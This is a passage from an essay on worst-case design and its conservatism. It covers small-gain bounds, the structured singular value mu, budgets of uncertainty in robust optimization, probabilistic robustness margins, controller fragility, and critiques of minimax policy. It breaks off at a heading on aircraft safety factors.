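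A stiffness that switches abruptly is a little worse. Copelli and Lindenberg (2018), in *Phase-Induced (In)-Stability in Coupled Parametric Oscillators*, study oscillators whose stiffness alternates between two values. For a single spring, we can find the limit from the energy gained and lost. Let the stiffness be 1 + *A* while the weight moves inwards and 1 − *A* while it moves outwards. Without friction, each half swing would multiply the amplitude by √[(1 + *A*)/(1 − *A*)], which is roughly 1 + *A*. Friction reduces the amplitude by about 3.1% per half swing, so the motion grows if *A* is above about 0.031. No other pattern of stiffness changes of that size would add energy faster.

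| Error in the spring | Size at which stability fails | Slack factor of the 0.02 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant softening | 1 | 50 |
| Smooth variation at twice the natural frequency | 0.04 | 2 |
| Switching at the most damaging moments | 0.031 | 1.6 |
| Force arriving a quarter of a cycle late | 0.02 | 1 |

The bound is the same in every row. It is almost worthless for a constant error and quite good for an error whose timing matches the motion. With less friction, the contrast grows. Xie and colleagues built a pendulum with a quality factor of about 195. If we treat it as a linear oscillator, the small-gain limit is about 0.5%, and a smooth variation in stiffness should cause instability at about 1%. The slack factor for a constant softening is about 195, but for the smooth variation it is still 2. (In the real pendulum, the swings eventually stop growing because the linear equation no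 longer holds at large angles.)

How conservative a worst-case bound is therefore depends on whether the unknown quantity is fixed or can vary in the most harmful way. Shlegeris drew a similar distinction between a process that searches for failures and one that does not. But the spring can vary harmfully without anyone intending it, for example if a nearby motor happens to vibrate it at the wrong frequency. *Parametric Resonance in Networked Oscillators* (2024) explains that, with slight friction, a small variation causes instability only near twice the natural frequency. An engineer who knows that nothing in the building vibrates near that frequency can rule out this danger.

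Without such knowledge, a cautious design can add unnecessary friction. Suppose the engineer knows the stiffness only to within 20%. To satisfy the small-gain test, she must reduce the peak gain to 5, which takes about ten times as much friction. If the error is constant, the system is stable without any of the added friction. If the stiffness could switch at the most damaging moments, she would need about six times the original friction, so the test would require more than necessary, but less than twice as much.

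### An exact condition for the wrong set

Doyle describes how robust control theorists reinterpreted the small-gain theorem. In the 1960s it gave a *sufficient* condition for stability, so a loop that failed the test might still be stable. Doyle notes that the same condition is both necessary and sufficient when the uncertainty set contains every error whose gain is below the limit, whatever its timing. If the peak gain is 50, some error in that set with a gain of about 0.02 will destabilize the loop. On this view, the conservatism comes from applying the theorem to a machine whose real errors belong to a much smaller set, not from the theorem itself.

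Once theorists had a condition that was exact for one uncertainty set, they could ask how much it overstated the danger for others. Doyle credits this emphasis on necessity with much of the later work on measuring and reducing conservatism.

H-infinity design has the same difficulty with disturbances. The peak gain of 50 applies when an outside force pushes the weight at exactly its natural frequency, but random shaking usually spreads its power over many frequencies. If a force with the same average power is spread evenly over frequencies from 0 to 10 radians per second, the typical displacement is about 2.8 times the typical force, instead of 50 times. An engineer who designs for the worst frequency is therefore guarding against a displacement about 18 times as large as the one she expects from random shaking.

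Doyle concedes that assuming adversarial noise "would seem misguided" if it did not let engineers treat noise and errors in the model together. He says they "compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything". He also reports a remedy from a 1996 thesis by Paganini, which still calculates a worst case, but over a more realistic set of disturbances, those that pass statistical tests for random noise. A force concentrated at one frequency would fail such tests, so the designer no longer has to guard against it.

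### Structured and unstructured uncertainty

Engineers call uncertainty *unstructured* when they know only how large an error can be, and *structured* when they also know which quantities vary and how these enter the equations. *Feedback System Design with an Uncertain Plant* (Milich, Valavani and Athans, 1986) describes a typical case with both kinds. An engineer may have equations for a machine's slow behaviour but not know some of the numbers in them, which is structured uncertainty. She may also have left the machine's fast vibrations out of the equations and know only a limit on their size, which is unstructured uncertainty.

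One way to handle both is to enlarge the limit until it also covers the unknown numbers. Milich and colleagues object that this discards information about direction and leads to "an overly conservative design". An engineer can ignore an error in a number if it can only move the loop away from instability. If she doesn't know the direction, she has to assume that every error moves the loop towards instability.

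The loss can be much greater when several parts are uncertain. Suppose a machine has two such parts, A and B. A signal leaving B is a hundred times larger when it reaches A, and a signal leaving A is a hundred times smaller when it reaches B. Part A multiplies the signal it receives by an unknown number *a*, and part B multiplies its signal by an unknown number *b*. A signal that travels all the way round comes back multiplied by

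*a* × 1/100 × *b* × 100 = *ab*.

The loop is stable as long as *a* and *b* are both smaller than 1 in size. The unstructured test uses only the largest amplification between the parts, which is 100, so it guarantees stability only for errors below 0.01. Its uncertainty set includes an error that sends the signal arriving at A out of B, along a path that does not exist in the real machine. A 1% leak along that path would keep a signal going forever.

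If we replace 100 with a million, the true limit on *a* and *b* is still 1, but the unstructured limit falls to one millionth. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) makes the general point that the unstructured test is exact for unstructured errors but "could be arbitrarily conservative" for structured ones. Doyle writes that it is easy to construct machines that have an enormous peak gain but cannot be destabilized by any error of the permitted form.

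### The structured singular value

To replace the peak gain, Doyle introduced the *structured singular value*, written *μ* (mu). Let the matrix *M* describe how the rest of the machine amplifies signals between the uncertain parts at a given frequency. Let *Δ* be an error of the permitted form and σ̄(*Δ*) its size. A signal can circulate forever when det(*I* − *MΔ*) = 0, so the definition is

*μ*(*M*) = 1 / min { σ̄(*Δ*) : *Δ* has the permitted form and det(*I* − *MΔ*) = 0 }.

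If no permitted error satisfies the equation, *μ* is zero. Otherwise, *μ* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest permitted error that causes instability. Engineers usually scale the errors so that 1 is the largest they expect. A peak *μ* of 0.5 means that the loop can tolerate errors up to twice that size, and a peak of 2 means that it can tolerate errors only up to half that size. For the machine with parts A and B, *μ* is 1, while the unstructured test gives 100.

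A change of units shows how to get from 100 to 1. If the engineer measures the signals at A in units a hundred times larger, the amplification is 1 in both directions. The unstructured test now guarantees stability for all errors below 1, which is the right answer. Changing units cannot affect whether a machine is stable, but it does affect the unstructured bound. The standard upper bound on *μ* makes use of this:

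*μ*(*M*) ≤ min over *D* of σ̄(*DMD*⁻¹),

where σ̄ is the largest amplification and the matrices *D* represent changes of units that leave the form of the errors intact. The engineer looks for the units in which the unstructured test is least pessimistic.

Changing units does not help with the spring, because the spring has only one uncertain quantity. The useful fact is that *d* is a real number, so it can change the size of a force but not its timing. MathWorks' *Robust Performance Measure for Mu Synthesis*, a guide to the company's control software, describes a second set of scalings, called G scalings, that can lower the bound when some of the unknowns are real.

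The same method can check performance as well as stability. To test whether errors stay no larger than the disturbances that cause them, an engineer adds an imaginary uncertain part that feeds the error back in as a disturbance. By the small-gain theorem, the expanded loop is stable for every such part with a gain of at most 1 exactly when the machine meets the performance requirement. Doyle's 1985 paper calls this "the real payoff" for using *μ*, since one calculation checks both stability and performance.

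### Why engineers compute two bounds

Computing *μ* exactly is generally infeasible for large problems. *Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023), which describes software for modelling spacecraft, cites Braatz and colleagues (1994) for the result that the exact computation is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the shortest route through many cities.

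Errors interact, which makes the worst case hard to find. Twenty unknown numbers, each at its highest or lowest value, make more than a million combinations, and the worst case may not be among them. One older method lets two of the unknowns vary freely and sets the others to their extremes. According to ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, this takes *N*(*N* − 1)2ᴺ⁻³ searches for *N* unknowns. For twenty unknowns that is about 50 million, and the method repeats them for each size of error it tries.

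Instead, engineers compute an upper and a lower bound on *μ*. *Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows* (2024) explains that the upper bound can prove that a system is stable, while the lower bound can prove that it is not. To get a lower bound, an algorithm searches for an error that destabilizes the system. If it finds one of size 0.8, then *μ* is at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the engineer can check whether that error makes physical sense.

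If the upper and lower bounds on *μ* meet, they give its exact value. If they don't, the gap between them limits how conservative the upper bound can be. Unless the gap is large, an engineer can therefore tell whether an alarming result reflects a fault in the design or a weakness in the analysis.

In practice the calculation covers only a list of frequencies, as *dkpy* (2025) describes in presenting a Python toolbox for robust control. This can make the result too optimistic. For the spring with a constant *d*, the exact value of *μ* is 1 at zero frequency and 0 at every other frequency, because the only way to destabilize the spring is to remove the restoring force entirely. An engineer who computed *μ* exactly but left zero off the list would wrongly conclude that every value of *d* was safe. ONERA's review describes methods that avoid this problem by proving bounds for whole intervals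 of frequency.

### How large the gaps are

When the uncertain parts can shift the timing of signals as well as their size, the bounds are usually close. Doyle reported in 1985 that the upper bound is exact for up to three separate parts of this kind. In extensive computer experiments with more parts, his upper and lower bounds never differed by more than about 15%, though he warned that worse cases might exist but be hard to find. With more than one real-valued unknown, like the stiffness of a spring, the true value could be far below the upper bound.

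*A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values* (2016) gives a similar, later example with a ten-by-ten matrix that mixes real and other kinds of uncertainty. The upper bound is 4.453. An existing algorithm gave a lower bound of 4.224, and the paper's method raised it to 4.386 by finding a smaller error that causes instability. This narrowed the gap from about 5.4% to 1.5% without changing the upper bound.

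In some special problems, the bounds can be compared with exact answers. *Exact Solution for the Rank-One Structured Singular Value* (2023) finds that, in a problem from fluid flow, the standard upper bound was within 5% of the true value and the lower bound within 1%. *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability* (2015) proves that the upper bound is exact for the most common forms of uncertainty when the matrix entries are all positive or zero.

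ONERA's comparison, the most extensive of these, covers 36 published test problems, including a space shuttle, the Cassini spacecraft, a helicopter and a biochemical network. In 29 of them, all the unknowns are real numbers, the kind that Doyle had found most troublesome. Using the best lower bound for each problem, ONERA found an average gap of 12.71% between the bounds across these 29. The bounds essentially met in 19 of them, so the gap in the other ten averaged roughly 37%.

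ONERA then applied branch and bound to those ten. This method divides the uncertainty set into smaller boxes and computes an upper bound for each, since a bound is usually tighter when the unknowns have less room to vary. The average gap over all 29 problems fell to 0.95%. The lower bounds had therefore been nearly right, and most of the gap had come from pessimism in the upper bounds. Removing that pessimism sometimes took a great deal of computing. For the seven problems with other kinds of uncertainty, ONERA reports that it obtained the exact value every time.

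One of ONERA's aircraft examples shows that the method can handle realistic problems. It models the sideways motion of a passenger aircraft with 46 state variables and 20 unknown real numbers. Fourteen of the unknowns stay within fixed ranges, and the analysis, a variant of *μ* called skew-*μ*, finds how far the other six can vary before the aircraft becomes unstable. ONERA's preferred algorithm found the exact answer for this aircraft and for a missile in an average of 3.8 seconds.

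These tools can also show an engineer where a design needs attention. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) computes *μ* for a drone at a series of flight design points. The values were above 1 at two of the points for yaw control (turning left or right) and below 1 at all the others. These bounds are not vacuous, because the engineer can use them to accept most of the design and focus on the two points that need more work or a closer analysis.

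Engineers can use *μ* to improve a controller as well as to check one. Doyle's method alternates between finding the best controller for the current choice of units and finding the best units for that controller. He cautions that the procedure may not reach the best combination, although each step is manageable. The MathWorks software also minimizes the upper bound. If the bound is loose, the designer may give up performance to protect the machine from an error that cannot happen.

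An upper bound can mislead even specialists if they read it as a measurement. *Worst Case Analysis of a Simple MIMO Mass-Spring-Damper System* (Halton, Hayes and Iordanov, 2005) covers two masses joined by springs and dampers. The masses can differ from their expected values by up to 50%, the springs by up to 40% and the dampers by up to 30%, but none of these values changes over time. A calculation at 300 frequencies gave an upper bound of 0.921, which suggested that the system was stable for every permitted combination. When the researchers covered whole intervals of frequency, the upper bound rose to 1.136, and they concluded that the system was not robustly stable.

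Their lower bound was only 0.518, so they had not found any permitted combination that made the system unstable. Basic physics shows that none exists. Every mass, spring and damper stays positive throughout its range, and a system made only of such parts has no source of energy, so its motion must die away. Stability can fail only if one of them falls to zero. As the errors grow together, a mass would reach zero first, at twice its permitted error, so the true *μ* is about 0.5. The lower bound was nearly right, but the upper bound was too high by a factor of about 2.3, which was enough to make a safe system look unsafe.

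## How large to make the set of cases guarded against

An engineer who calculates *μ* still has to decide how much error to expect in each quantity. A range that is too narrow leaves out cases that can happen, and one that is too wide reduces performance. This loss of performance is easiest to see in robust optimization, where it appears directly in the value of the plan.

### Every number at its worst at once

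In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed planning with uncertain numbers by assuming that they all take their worst possible values at the same time.

Suppose a truck can carry 2,000 kg and its owner wants to load as many of 100 crates as he can. Each crate is labeled 20 kg but may weigh up to 2 kg more or less. If the labels are right, all 100 crates fit. Under Soyster's method, the owner counts each crate as 22 kg and loads 90. He cannot overload the truck, but he leaves ten crates behind. If each crate is equally likely to be 2 kg over or 2 kg under, independently of the rest, the chance that all 100 are over is less than one in 10³⁰.

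*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) gave its name to the performance that a plan gives up in the expected case to be protected in the worst one. The owner's price of robustness is 10% of the load.

We can write the truck's limit in a general form. Let *x*ⱼ be the amount of item *j* in the plan, *a*ⱼ its listed weight, *â*ⱼ the largest error in that weight, and *b* the limit. A robust plan has to satisfy

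Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + protection ≤ *b*,

where the protection is spare room for errors. Soyster's protection is Σ *â*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ|, the sum of all the largest errors. Engineers can pile up safety margins in much the same way.

In the late 1990s Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and independently El Ghaoui and colleagues, replaced this with a smaller set. In its simplest form their protection is

Ω √(Σ *â*ⱼ²*x*ⱼ²).

The uncertainty set is now an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the listed values, and the number Ω sets its size. It leaves out the corners, where a great many errors reach their extremes together. If the errors are independent and symmetric (as likely to be a given amount over as under), the chance of breaking the limit is at most e^(−Ω²/2). To keep it below 1%, the truck's owner needs an Ω of about 3.03. The protection for 97 crates is then just under 60 kg, so 97 crates fit. The set still includes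 cases where all 97 are 0.6 kg too heavy, or where nine are a full 2 kg too heavy.

The square root makes the problem nonlinear, which is a particular nuisance when decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to load a crate onto a truck.

### A budget of uncertainty

Bertsimas and Sim found a way to keep the problem linear. They suppose that nature can push only a limited number of the coefficients, Γ (gamma), to their worst values. The protection is then

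the largest sum of *â*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ| over any Γ of the uncertain items.

Setting Γ to zero gives no protection, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's method. Bertsimas and colleagues call Γ a "budget of uncertainty". It need not be a whole number. For example, a budget of 33.9 covers 33 coefficients at their worst values and one more that moves nine-tenths of the way to its worst value.

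The budget gives two guarantees. If no more than Γ coefficients change, the plan is certain to stay within the limit. If more of them change, it will probably still do so, because some of the errors cancel. For *n* independent, symmetric errors, the chance of breaking the limit is at most about

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√*n*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bertsimas and Sim worked out how large Γ has to be to keep that chance below 1%.

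| Uncertain coefficients | Budget Γ needed | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

For large *n* the required budget is roughly 1 + 2.33√*n*, while Soyster's protection grows in proportion to *n*. With only five coefficients, the budget can't be smaller than Soyster's full protection, because all five can reach their worst values together with a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is already above the target.

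For the truck, a budget of 24.3 means 48.6 kg of protection, and again 97 crates fit. Bertsimas and Sim compare how conservative budgets and ellipsoids are in general, but they call the result inconclusive and would rather judge the methods on real problems. They show that the ellipsoid can need much less protection in some problems, by a factor that grows with the fourth root of *n*, whereas the budget's advantage never exceeds a constant factor. On average, the two need protection of the same order.

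### What protection cost in three experiments

Their first experiment is a larger version of the truck problem. The planner wants the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a capacity of 4,000. The items have listed weights of 20 to 29, each uncertain by 10%. With no protection the best load is worth 5,592, and with Soyster's full protection it is worth 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. A budget of 36.8 keeps the chance of overloading to at most 0.57% and yields 5,506, a loss of 1.5%. Full protection therefore gives up another 4% of the value to remove a risk of at most 1 in 175.

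The budget helped much less in PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 411 constraints. Bertsimas and Sim assumed that the oddly precise coefficients in its inequalities could be off by 2%. Full protection made the objective 7.11% worse. Accepting a 2.3% chance of violation reduced this only to 6.90%, and even accepting a 50% chance left the objective 3.68% worse. No constraint had more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so errors had little chance to cancel.

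In the third experiment, an investor can choose among 150 stocks with expected returns from about 15% to 20%. Stocks with higher expected returns are riskier. In the simulations, each stock ends at the top or bottom of its range with equal probability, independently of the others. The last column of the table is computed from the ranges, and the other columns come from the experiment.

| Budget Γ | Best portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation | Lowest in 10,000 simulations | If every stock does its worst |
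|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Riskiest stock only | 20.0% | 28.9 points | −9% | −9% |
| 20 to 40 | All 150 stocks | 16.8% | 1.3 points | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 41 | Safest stock only | 15.0% | 2.4 points | 12.7% | 12.7% |

As the budget rises from zero, the investor diversifies. But at a budget of about 41, the best portfolio suddenly switches to a single stock, which is also what Soyster's method gives. This switch lowers the expected return by 1.8 percentage points and nearly doubles the standard deviation, but improves the lowest simulated return by 0.2 points.

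The last column shows why. Diversification works because some stocks do well when others do badly. If every stock does its worst at once, spreading the money doesn't help, so the investor may as well hold the one stock with the best worst case. As with the building owner's sixth scenario, making the set too large leads the planner to reject a precaution that works well in milder cases.

### Errors with a common cause

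These savings depend on the errors being independent, but real stocks often fall together. In a crash, the diversified investor's return could be much closer to the 1.4% in the last column than to the 12.5% beside it, and Soyster's choice would look wise.

The truck example has the same weakness. Suppose every label came from one faulty scale, equally likely to read 10% low or 10% high. When it reads low, the 97 crates weigh 2,134 kg, so the owner overloads the truck half the time while believing the chance is below 1%.

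In Bertsimas and Sim's version for correlated errors, the planner models each coefficient as a mix of a few independent sources of error, such as the economic factors that move a whole stock market, and sets the budget over those sources. The required Γ depends on the number of sources, and with five or fewer the planner is back to full protection. The planner therefore needs to know how many independent sources of error there are, which may be very few even among 2,000 uncertain numbers.

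This also uses structure to shrink a set, and it has the same risk. If the knowledge is wrong, the smaller set omits cases that can happen.

### A guarantee with a cliff just outside it

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that worst-case design is often riskier than it appears because the cases in the designer's model may not match the cases that can really occur. The guarantee is useful where the two overlap. Effort spent on impossible cases is wasted, and the designer has no guarantee for possible cases that the model leaves out. An uncertainty set can easily be too large in one direction and too small in another.

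Enlarging the set also fails to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove, for a broad class of linear systems with one input and one output, that any controller with a guarantee over some range of parameters will fail at some value outside that range. One of their examples is a tank that drains through an outlet. Near a steady water level *H*, the key coefficient in the linear model is proportional to 1/√*H*, so it is ten times as large at one centimetre as at one metre and grows without limit as the tank empties. A designer who puts an upper bound on the coefficient is implicitly assuming that the water never falls below some level. If he instead allows every value from minus to plus infinity, the worst-case test is vacuous because no controller can pass it.

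Their main example has two controllers for a simple machine. If *y* is the distance from the target and *u* the control action, the machine obeys

*y*′ = *p y* + *q u*.

The machine tends to return to the target by itself when *p* is negative and to run away from it when *p* is positive. The strength of the control action is *q*. The designer expects *p* to be −10 and *q* to be 20, and guards against errors of up to 17 in each. That gives a box in which *p* runs from −27 to 7 and *q* from 3 to 37.

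Controller A responds with a lag and, if the error persists, eventually pushes back with three times the error. Its loop is stable if *p* < 10 and *p* < 3*q*, which is true everywhere in the box. Controller B pushes back at once with twice the error. Its loop is stable only if *p* < 2*q*, which fails in one corner, about 0.02% of the box, where *p* is near 7 and *q* is near 3. Only A passes the worst-case test.

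Suppose *p* and *q* actually follow independent normal distributions around their expected values, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. We can then work out how often each controller fails.

- Controller A fails if *p* reaches 10, which is two standard deviations above its mean. The chance is about 2.3%. (Failures from *p* exceeding 3*q* add almost nothing.)
- Controller B fails if *p* − 2*q* reaches zero. This quantity has a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so zero is more than 3.5 standard deviations away. The chance is about 0.02%.

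Controller A, which has the guarantee, is therefore about 112 times as likely to be unstable as B. The box covers only 91% of the probability, and A becomes unstable at *p* = 10, just beyond the edge of the box at 7. B can be unstable inside the box, but only when *p* is unusually high while *q* is unusually low. In a second setting, A fails 0.6% of the time and B about once in 3.5 million, a ratio of roughly 22,000.

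The example is weaker evidence against worst-case design than these ratios make it seem. A third controller could push back at once, like B, but by three times the error. Its only condition is *p* < 3*q*. The largest error in *p* and *q* that it can always survive is 17.5, the same as for A.

| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Failures in the box of ±17 | Failures in a box of ±25 | Chance of failure, normal errors |
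|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lagged, strength 3 | 17.5 | None | 14% | 1 in 44 |
| B: immediate, strength 2 | 16.7 | 0.02% | 6% | 1 in 4,900 |
| Immediate, strength 3 | 17.5 | None | 6% | 1 in 19,000 |

The third controller has the guarantee and also fails less often than B, so a designer didn't have to choose between certainty inside the box and safety outside it. A and the third controller have the same worst-case margin, so a designer couldn't use it to tell the good controller from the bad one. The example supports a further check on designs that pass.

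### Looking past the edge of the set

One such check is to enlarge the set and see how quickly performance gets worse. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, recommend plotting a design's success rate against the size of the set. In the table, A's failure rate rises from zero to 14% as the box grows from ±17 to ±25, while B's reaches only 6%. Chen et al. note that in the second setting the margins alone, 49.6 for A and 46.4 for B, would have favoured A.

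Tolerating a few failures may not fix the margin. *Sample Reuse Techniques of Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2018) defines the *probabilistic robustness margin* as the largest set in which at least a chosen share of the cases work. If the designer accepts failures in 1% of the box, the margins in the first setting are 19.9 for A and 19.2 for B, so A still looks better. Chen and colleagues warn that any single margin can mislead in this way, because it doesn't describe what happens beyond it. Their methods also work for sets with "holes", so the designer can exclude physically impossible combinations and keep the rest.

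Random testing makes these plots practical to compute. If a design fails in at least 1% of the set, 459 random draws have at least a 99% chance of including a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 459 is just under 0.01. The number of draws is the same for two unknowns as for two hundred, whereas calculating *μ* exactly can become infeasible as the number of unknowns grows. But 459 draws would probably miss B's bad corner, since they have only about a 9% chance of landing in it even once.

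### Controllers that fail on their own rounding errors

A designer can also leave out a whole source of error. Robust controllers protect against differences between the machine and its model, but the usual design methods don't allow for errors in building the controller itself. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gives examples in which tiny changes to a controller's coefficients made the loop unstable. The examples cover the main design methods of the time, including H-infinity and *μ*.

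In the most alarming example, the controller for a magnetic suspension system could tolerate an error of only about 10⁻¹³ percent in its coefficients by the paper's measure, and no real device is that accurate.

That figure was itself very conservative. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio found that the loop remains stable with errors of up to 6.58% in every coefficient. The controller's coefficients range from about 1,500 to nearly 10¹⁸. The smallest destabilizing change, measured by its length as a vector, alters one of the small coefficients by about 1,180, or 80% of its value. Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure divides this change by the length of the full coefficient vector, which the largest coefficients dominate, so a large relative error appears tiny. Limiting the percentage error in each coefficient separately removes the problem.

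Another of the examples remained fragile under the better measure. Its error limit rose nearly 1,800-fold, from about 0.00002%, but was still only 0.0377%. The designers had optimized this controller only to survive an increase in the machine's gain of up to 3.5 times. Moreira and Basilio blame that narrow criterion, not H-infinity design as such. Mäkilä had said much the same in Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*, an exchange in which he called the problem well known and the examples poorly chosen.

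Both sides can be right. Better criteria avoid the fragility, but only if the designer first thinks of the error. Keel and Bhattacharyya observe that fragile controllers usually have very poor gain and phase margins, which measure tolerance of errors in signal strength and timing. Doyle's 1978 advice to test each design's margins separately would therefore catch many of them.

### When nobody knows the odds

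The case for accepting a small risk, whether on a truck or in a control loop, assumes that somebody knows the odds. If *p* and *q* were spread evenly over the designer's box instead of normally distributed, A would never fail and B would fail about once in 4,600 cases, reversing the ranking that Chen and colleagues found. They admit in their companion paper that designers generally don't know how fast the odds fall as errors get larger.

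The odds of failure don't matter against an opponent who can set *p* and *q* anywhere in the box, because the opponent would choose the corner where B fails, however small it was. A large enough search finds Garrabrant's one-in-many-thousands draw in the same way. Only a guarantee for the whole box, like A's, helps against such an opponent, and even that doesn't help if the opponent can also choose values outside the box. The designer therefore has to ask what prevents the opponent from doing so.

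The budget of uncertainty can still protect against an opponent, but only through its stricter guarantee, which covers up to Γ errors. Suppose a rival can sneak 2 kg into each of at most ten crates, and the other labels are accurate. With Γ = 10, the truck's owner reserves 20 kg and can safely load 99 crates, whichever ten the rival picks. This guarantee is certain and doesn't assume that errors are independent or symmetric. The second guarantee, which covers more than Γ errors with high probability, no longer holds. If the rival can reach every crate, the owner has to go back to loading 90. Γ now represents the number of crates the rival can reach, which the owner can check by inspecting the locks.

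Even without an opponent, a planner who is unsure of the distribution may do better by guarding against a set of cases. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a simulated test of managing a warehouse's stock with dynamic programming, which plans for an assumed distribution of demand, and with a robust method, which needs only a range. When the assumed distribution was exactly right, the two performed about equally well. When only its mean and variance were right, the robust method did better, by 10–13% as demand became more variable. This was one inventory problem, but it shows that protection isn't always a sacrifice on average, because the sacrifice is measured against an expected case that the planner may have got wrong.

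### Letting the data set the size

Economists who advise central banks have a related difficulty, because they know their model of the economy is only roughly right but have no agreed list of the ways it might be wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, study economies in which both private citizens and policy makers know that their models are approximations. In this approach, a policy maker guards against a set of alternative models near her own, so she has to decide how near a model must be to belong in the set.

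The two economists' work popularized a statistical answer, the *detection-error probability*. The policy maker simulates as many years of data from her own model and from an alternative as she really has. A statistician then picks the model that makes each simulated history more likely. If the statistician is wrong almost half the time, the policy maker cannot tell the models apart with her real data and should take the alternative seriously. If the statistician is almost never wrong, the policy maker would already have noticed that her model was failing. She therefore enlarges the set until the error rate for its worst model falls to a chosen level, often 10% or 20%.

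A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a central bank's model implies that its inflation forecasts are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. In the alternative, the forecasts are too low by *m* points on average. With *T* independent quarterly forecasts, the best test picks the alternative if the average error is above *m*/2. The chance of a mistake is the same whichever model is true:

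Φ(−*m*√*T*/2).

With 25 years of data, *T* is 100 and the chance of a mistake is 10% when *m* is about 0.26, so the bank would guard against a bias of up to about a quarter of a point. With a century of data, the limit would halve to 0.13. If the bank set the chance of a mistake at 20% instead of 10%, the limit with 25 years of data would be about 0.17.

The choice of 10% is still a judgement, but people can discuss it more sensibly than the radius of an ellipsoid. Unlike Soyster's, the method also gives a reason to exclude a case. It removes damaging alternatives that would have left obvious traces.

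Some dangerous alternatives leave no trace in the data. If two models differ only in conditions that have not yet occurred, the statistician can do no better than guess at random which is right, however much data there are. The same is true of an opponent who behaves normally until there is something to gain. Taken literally, the method would admit any such alternative, however terrible, and the resulting bound could be vacuous. In practice the economist avoids this by considering only alternatives of a convenient mathematical form, which again risks omitting something important.

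### Sims's criticism of minimax policy

Christopher Sims made this complaint about the whole programme in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, where he treats the minimax rule as a shortcut for people who don't have time to work out what they believe. Its recommendation is what someone with a particular set of beliefs would choose, so people using the rule can check whether those beliefs are sensible. If the beliefs are absurd, he says, they should reject the recommendation.

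We can try this on Sniedovich's building owner, who buys the very high level of protection for $12 million. The high level costs a total of $6 million in the first four scenarios and $13 million in the fifth. An owner who cares only about average cost should prefer the very high level only if scenario 5 has at least a 6/7 chance of happening, or about 86%. If she thinks that probability is far too high, she should reconsider, unless she has a special reason to fear the worst case, such as being unable to survive a larger loss.

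Sims also points out that people who apply the rule afresh to each decision can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a man thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 30% and 70%. He owes one friend $100 if it rains and another $100 if it stays dry. If he assumes the worst about each debt separately, he expects each to cost $70 and would pay $69 to be rid of it. He would pay $138 in total to escape two debts that together were certain to cost him $100. The mistake comes from assuming a different worst case for each decision, when the two can't both be true. He avoids it by considering both debts together.

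But Sims objects mainly to what goes into the set. The three applied papers he discusses, including one by Hansen and Sargent, deal carefully with uncertain coefficients in models that are valid only near the economy's normal state. He thinks other gaps in knowledge matter much more. Nobody knows whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, or how easily an economy could slip into a spiral of falling prices once interest rates are near zero and the central bank can no longer cut them. All three papers leave out the lower limit on interest rates. Sims worries that the "rhetoric of robustness" will lead people to give such omissions less attention.

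He gives a small algebraic example of how much uncertainty the form of a model can hide. A policy maker wants an outcome *y* and has an instrument *x* whose effect per unit is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. To minimize the expected squared miss, she should set *x* to *y*/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8*y*, because a stronger action also magnifies the uncertainty. If she wants *y* to be 11, the best setting is 8.8. But suppose her model measures everything as a departure from a normal year in which *x* and *y* are both 10. She then applies the 0.8 only to the extra 1 and sets *x* to 10.8. Ignoring the uncertainty would have given 11, so using this model she reduces *x* by only 0.2, although the uncertainty justified a reduction of 2.2.

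Sims thinks economists can use minimax calculations to alert people to beliefs they hadn't considered, but not "as a replacement for assessing uncertainty". He also doubts that minimax calculations are any easier than putting probabilities on the alternatives, which other economists had already done with models of about the same size.

His worry about interest rates became a practical one in December 2008, seven years after his article, when the US Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero. It kept the rate there for seven years. An adviser who had sized an uncertainty set from the previous four decades of American data would have had no example of a central bank that had run out of room to cut rates.

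## Safety factors and how engineers set them

An older way for engineers to allow for what their models leave out is to make a structure stronger than the calculations require. A *safety factor* is the required ratio of what a design can withstand to the load or exposure it is expected to meet. If a lift will carry at most 1,000 kg and its cable breaks at 10,000 kg, the safety factor is 10.

The extra strength protects against several kinds of problems. Loads and materials both vary. Some winters bring more snow than others, and two steel bars of the same grade rarely break at exactly the same force. With enough measurements, an engineer can estimate the probabilities of these variations. It is much harder to estimate the probability that the theory is wrong, that someone leaves out a bolt, or that the structure fails in a way nobody considered.

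A safety factor on one quantity may also give little protection against a failure that depends on another. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, although its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of a much stronger wind. It collapsed because the wind set the deck twisting and the twisting grew.

### The aircraft factor of 1.5

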